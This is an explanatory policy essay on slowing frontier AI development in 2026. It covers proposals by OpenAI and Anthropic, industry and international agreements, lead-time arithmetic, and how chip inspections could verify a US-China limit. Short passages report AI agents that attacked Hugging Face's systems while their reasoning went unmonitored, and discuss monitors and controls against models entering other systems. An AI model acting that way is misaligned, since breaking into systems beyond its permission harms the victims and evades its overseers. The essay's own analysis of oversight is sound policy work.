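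### What the developers propose

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They left any decision to slow down until later. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, agree that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much such automation would speed up AI capabilities.

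OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would be modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers, and that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. They now plan to go ahead without it and hope to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

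FINRA's strength comes largely from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, a government agency supervises FINRA, and a broker it expels loses much of its business. An AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its models. Such a body could still help developers agree on common tests, which any stronger arrangement would need.

On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proposals within hours of each other. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities, with developers raising the limits in stages as safety improves. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the first condition would be monitoring that lets people see and understand what a model is doing. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what part governments would play or what would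 happen to a company that broke the rules. In terms of the game, the proposal defines careful behaviour but doesn't provide for inspection or penalties.

Amodei wants both in American law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a full account of his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies. Besides embedded evaluators and the waiting period between models, he proposes:

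- **Risk assessments** each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and public reports of serious incidents.
- **Mandatory tests** by government agencies or licensed outsiders, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Capability thresholds** that no model may pass without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set them, and Amodei suggests no figures.

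Amodei's proposals have grown stricter within a few months. In June, he asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block deployment. In November, he extended the proposals to training and use inside the company, which matters most for misalignment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports all of these powers but would rather cap the computing that companies use for AI research than rely on Amodei's thresholds. Regulators' judgements about whether a model is safe enough will be disputed, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. A cap on computing avoids that dispute, but it treats careful and careless companies alike.

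The tests may also become a formality. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic already has one safety framework written to satisfy California's law and another that it treats as the real one. A legal duty to test would still cover companies that currently promise very little, but it wouldn't make them look hard for problems.

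### Who objects, and who carries on

President Trump has opposed slowing down, saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. A federal law like the one Amodei proposed would normally need Trump's signature, so it has little chance while he holds that view.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, has an interest in demand for them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long criticised American limits on chip exports to China, while Amodei wants tighter ones. Huang also seems to have the president's support. thezvi's *AI #196* says that Trump intervened to have him reinstated as chief executive after the market fell sharply. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that when Huang later testified before Congress, he mostly said he did not know or recall.

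Other critics fear regulatory capture, in which the leading companies write rules that keep smaller ones out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. UA.News reports that critics gained a new argument in October 2026 with the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei calls for federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

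The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and most of them distrust the industry. Exempting small companies might also help. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their heavier duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. But as Lawfare points out, startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the extra work. Capture is a good reason to watch who writes the tests and who sits on the agency, but a weaker reason to have no tests, since that would also suit the largest companies.

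Meanwhile, competitors keep releasing models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google is helping to set up the standards body, so it isn't against coordination in general, but it hasn't announced a delay like Anthropic's. Each release makes it harder for Anthropic to extend its delay.

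### The Accord and the Paris call

The most prominent agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls that stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim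 to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

These measures would strengthen monitoring, and an auditor could have noticed that OpenAI wasn't reading the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Accord provides some of the inspection that a pacing agreement would need, but none of its dates limits how fast a company may develop its models. It also leaves much of the judgement to the companies' own boards.

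In November, a group of governments and companies issued the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The American and Chinese governments had not signed, and neither had Google or Meta.

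Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he had nothing against the AI safety declaration Canada joined, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which could be useful even without regulators because it would let outsiders compare models that companies now describe in different ways.

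### How much time American developers could buy alone

If every American developer slowed down and nobody else did, the time they gained would depend on their lead. Amodei puts that lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. In late 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind. Both Epoch estimates predate the models that caused so much alarm in 2026, so the gaps may have changed.

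Suppose the Americans cut their speed to a fraction *f* of its present level, while the others carry on at the speed the Americans used to have. A lead of *L* months then disappears after *L*/(1 − *f*) months:

| Lead | Lasts if Americans stop | Lasts if they go at half speed | Total delay either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
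| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |

If American developers slow to half speed, their lead lasts twice as long as it would if they stopped, but they still make half their usual progress in that time. The total delay equals the lead however they spread it. The delay might be longer in practice, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. If Chinese developers slowed to three-quarters speed as a result, the Americans could stop for 16 months before losing a 12-month lead.

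A single American holdout would do more damage. American companies are only a few months apart, so if Google stayed out of an agreement, the others could gain only that much time before Google took the lead. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law covering every developer would prevent this.

Even a law may delay AI progress less than it appears to. Lifland modelled the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei proposes and estimated that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if research continues, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.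 These figures are medians with wide uncertainty, from a group that favours much stronger measures.

A one-year lead would roughly cover the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Lifland thinks the world needs many years. If he is right, no American agreement would provide enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

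The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, suggests that starting with domestic regulation may still be good. This makes sense even for someone who thinks only an international agreement would be enough, because a government that has never inspected its own developers will find it hard to tell another country what inspectors should look for.

### What an agreement with China would have to verify

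After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. The channel, which Amodei welcomed, could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if one country's agents broke into the other's systems.

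Governments can use an incident channel to share only what they know. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were behind it. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials would have had nothing useful to report during those four days. An incident channel therefore gives developers another reason to monitor their models well.

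Neither government has agreed to limit development. If both did, each would want proof that the other was complying, and inspectors would probably start by checking chips. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives considerable leverage to anyone trying to restrain it. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so inspectors could compare factory records with the chips in declared data centres.

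Inspectors wouldn't have to find every chip. Suppose training a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. A state that hid 10,000 chips would need 900 days. If it had declared a million chips and then moved 10,000 of them to a secret site, inspectors who tried to locate 500 randomly chosen declared chips would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If it moved only 1,000, their chance would fall to 39%, but the secret site would need almost 25 years to train the model.

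These numbers get worse with time. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third, the 10,000 hidden chips could do the job in 300 days, so inspectors would have to look for smaller sites every year. Random checks also find only declared chips. China makes some of its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as data centres. American officials would have to offer the same access in return.

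A chip in its declared place can still be used for forbidden work, because serving customers, running safety experiments and training a new model all use similar hardware. Inspectors could require data centres to keep tamper-proof records of their work, then rerun a random sample of it on computers both sides trust to check that the results match. They could also limit the fast connections between groups of chips, which large training runs need more than most other work does. States would object, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report, that inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. A sealed facility that reports only whether the records match would reveal much less, though both sides would have to trust its equipment.

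Other improvements need few chips and might leave no trace in such records. Researchers can make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or instructions, as Google's Project Zero did with GPT-4 Turbo. A verified limit on training would not stop this, so the parties would have to keep testing old models for new abilities.

They would also have to act on what the inspectors found. In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to build a weapon after it dropped its commitments. Suppose a state could pass the agreed AI limit four months after it began cheating. If inspectors visit every three months and the other side needs two months to respond, a state that starts cheating just after a visit could pass the limit before the other side has responded. Monthly visits would let the other side respond with at least a month to spare.

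Whether China accepts a limit could depend on where the limit starts. If every company froze at its present level, the agreement would preserve the American lead, and China would have little reason to sign. Letting laggards catch up would be easier to negotiate, but more companies would then have models at the most dangerous level allowed. Export controls create a similar difficulty. Amodei wants to combine American pacing with tighter controls on chips and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. The controls could lengthen the American lead, which would give American developers more room to slow down. They also give China a reason to make a deal, but only if the United States is willing to relax them.

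Even a well-verified agreement would leave today's models in use. Calder's monitors would still have to find the ten dangerous sessions among ten million a day, and its staff would still have to decide what its agents may do unsupervised. People who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep improving it with fewer chips than any limit inspectors could enforce.
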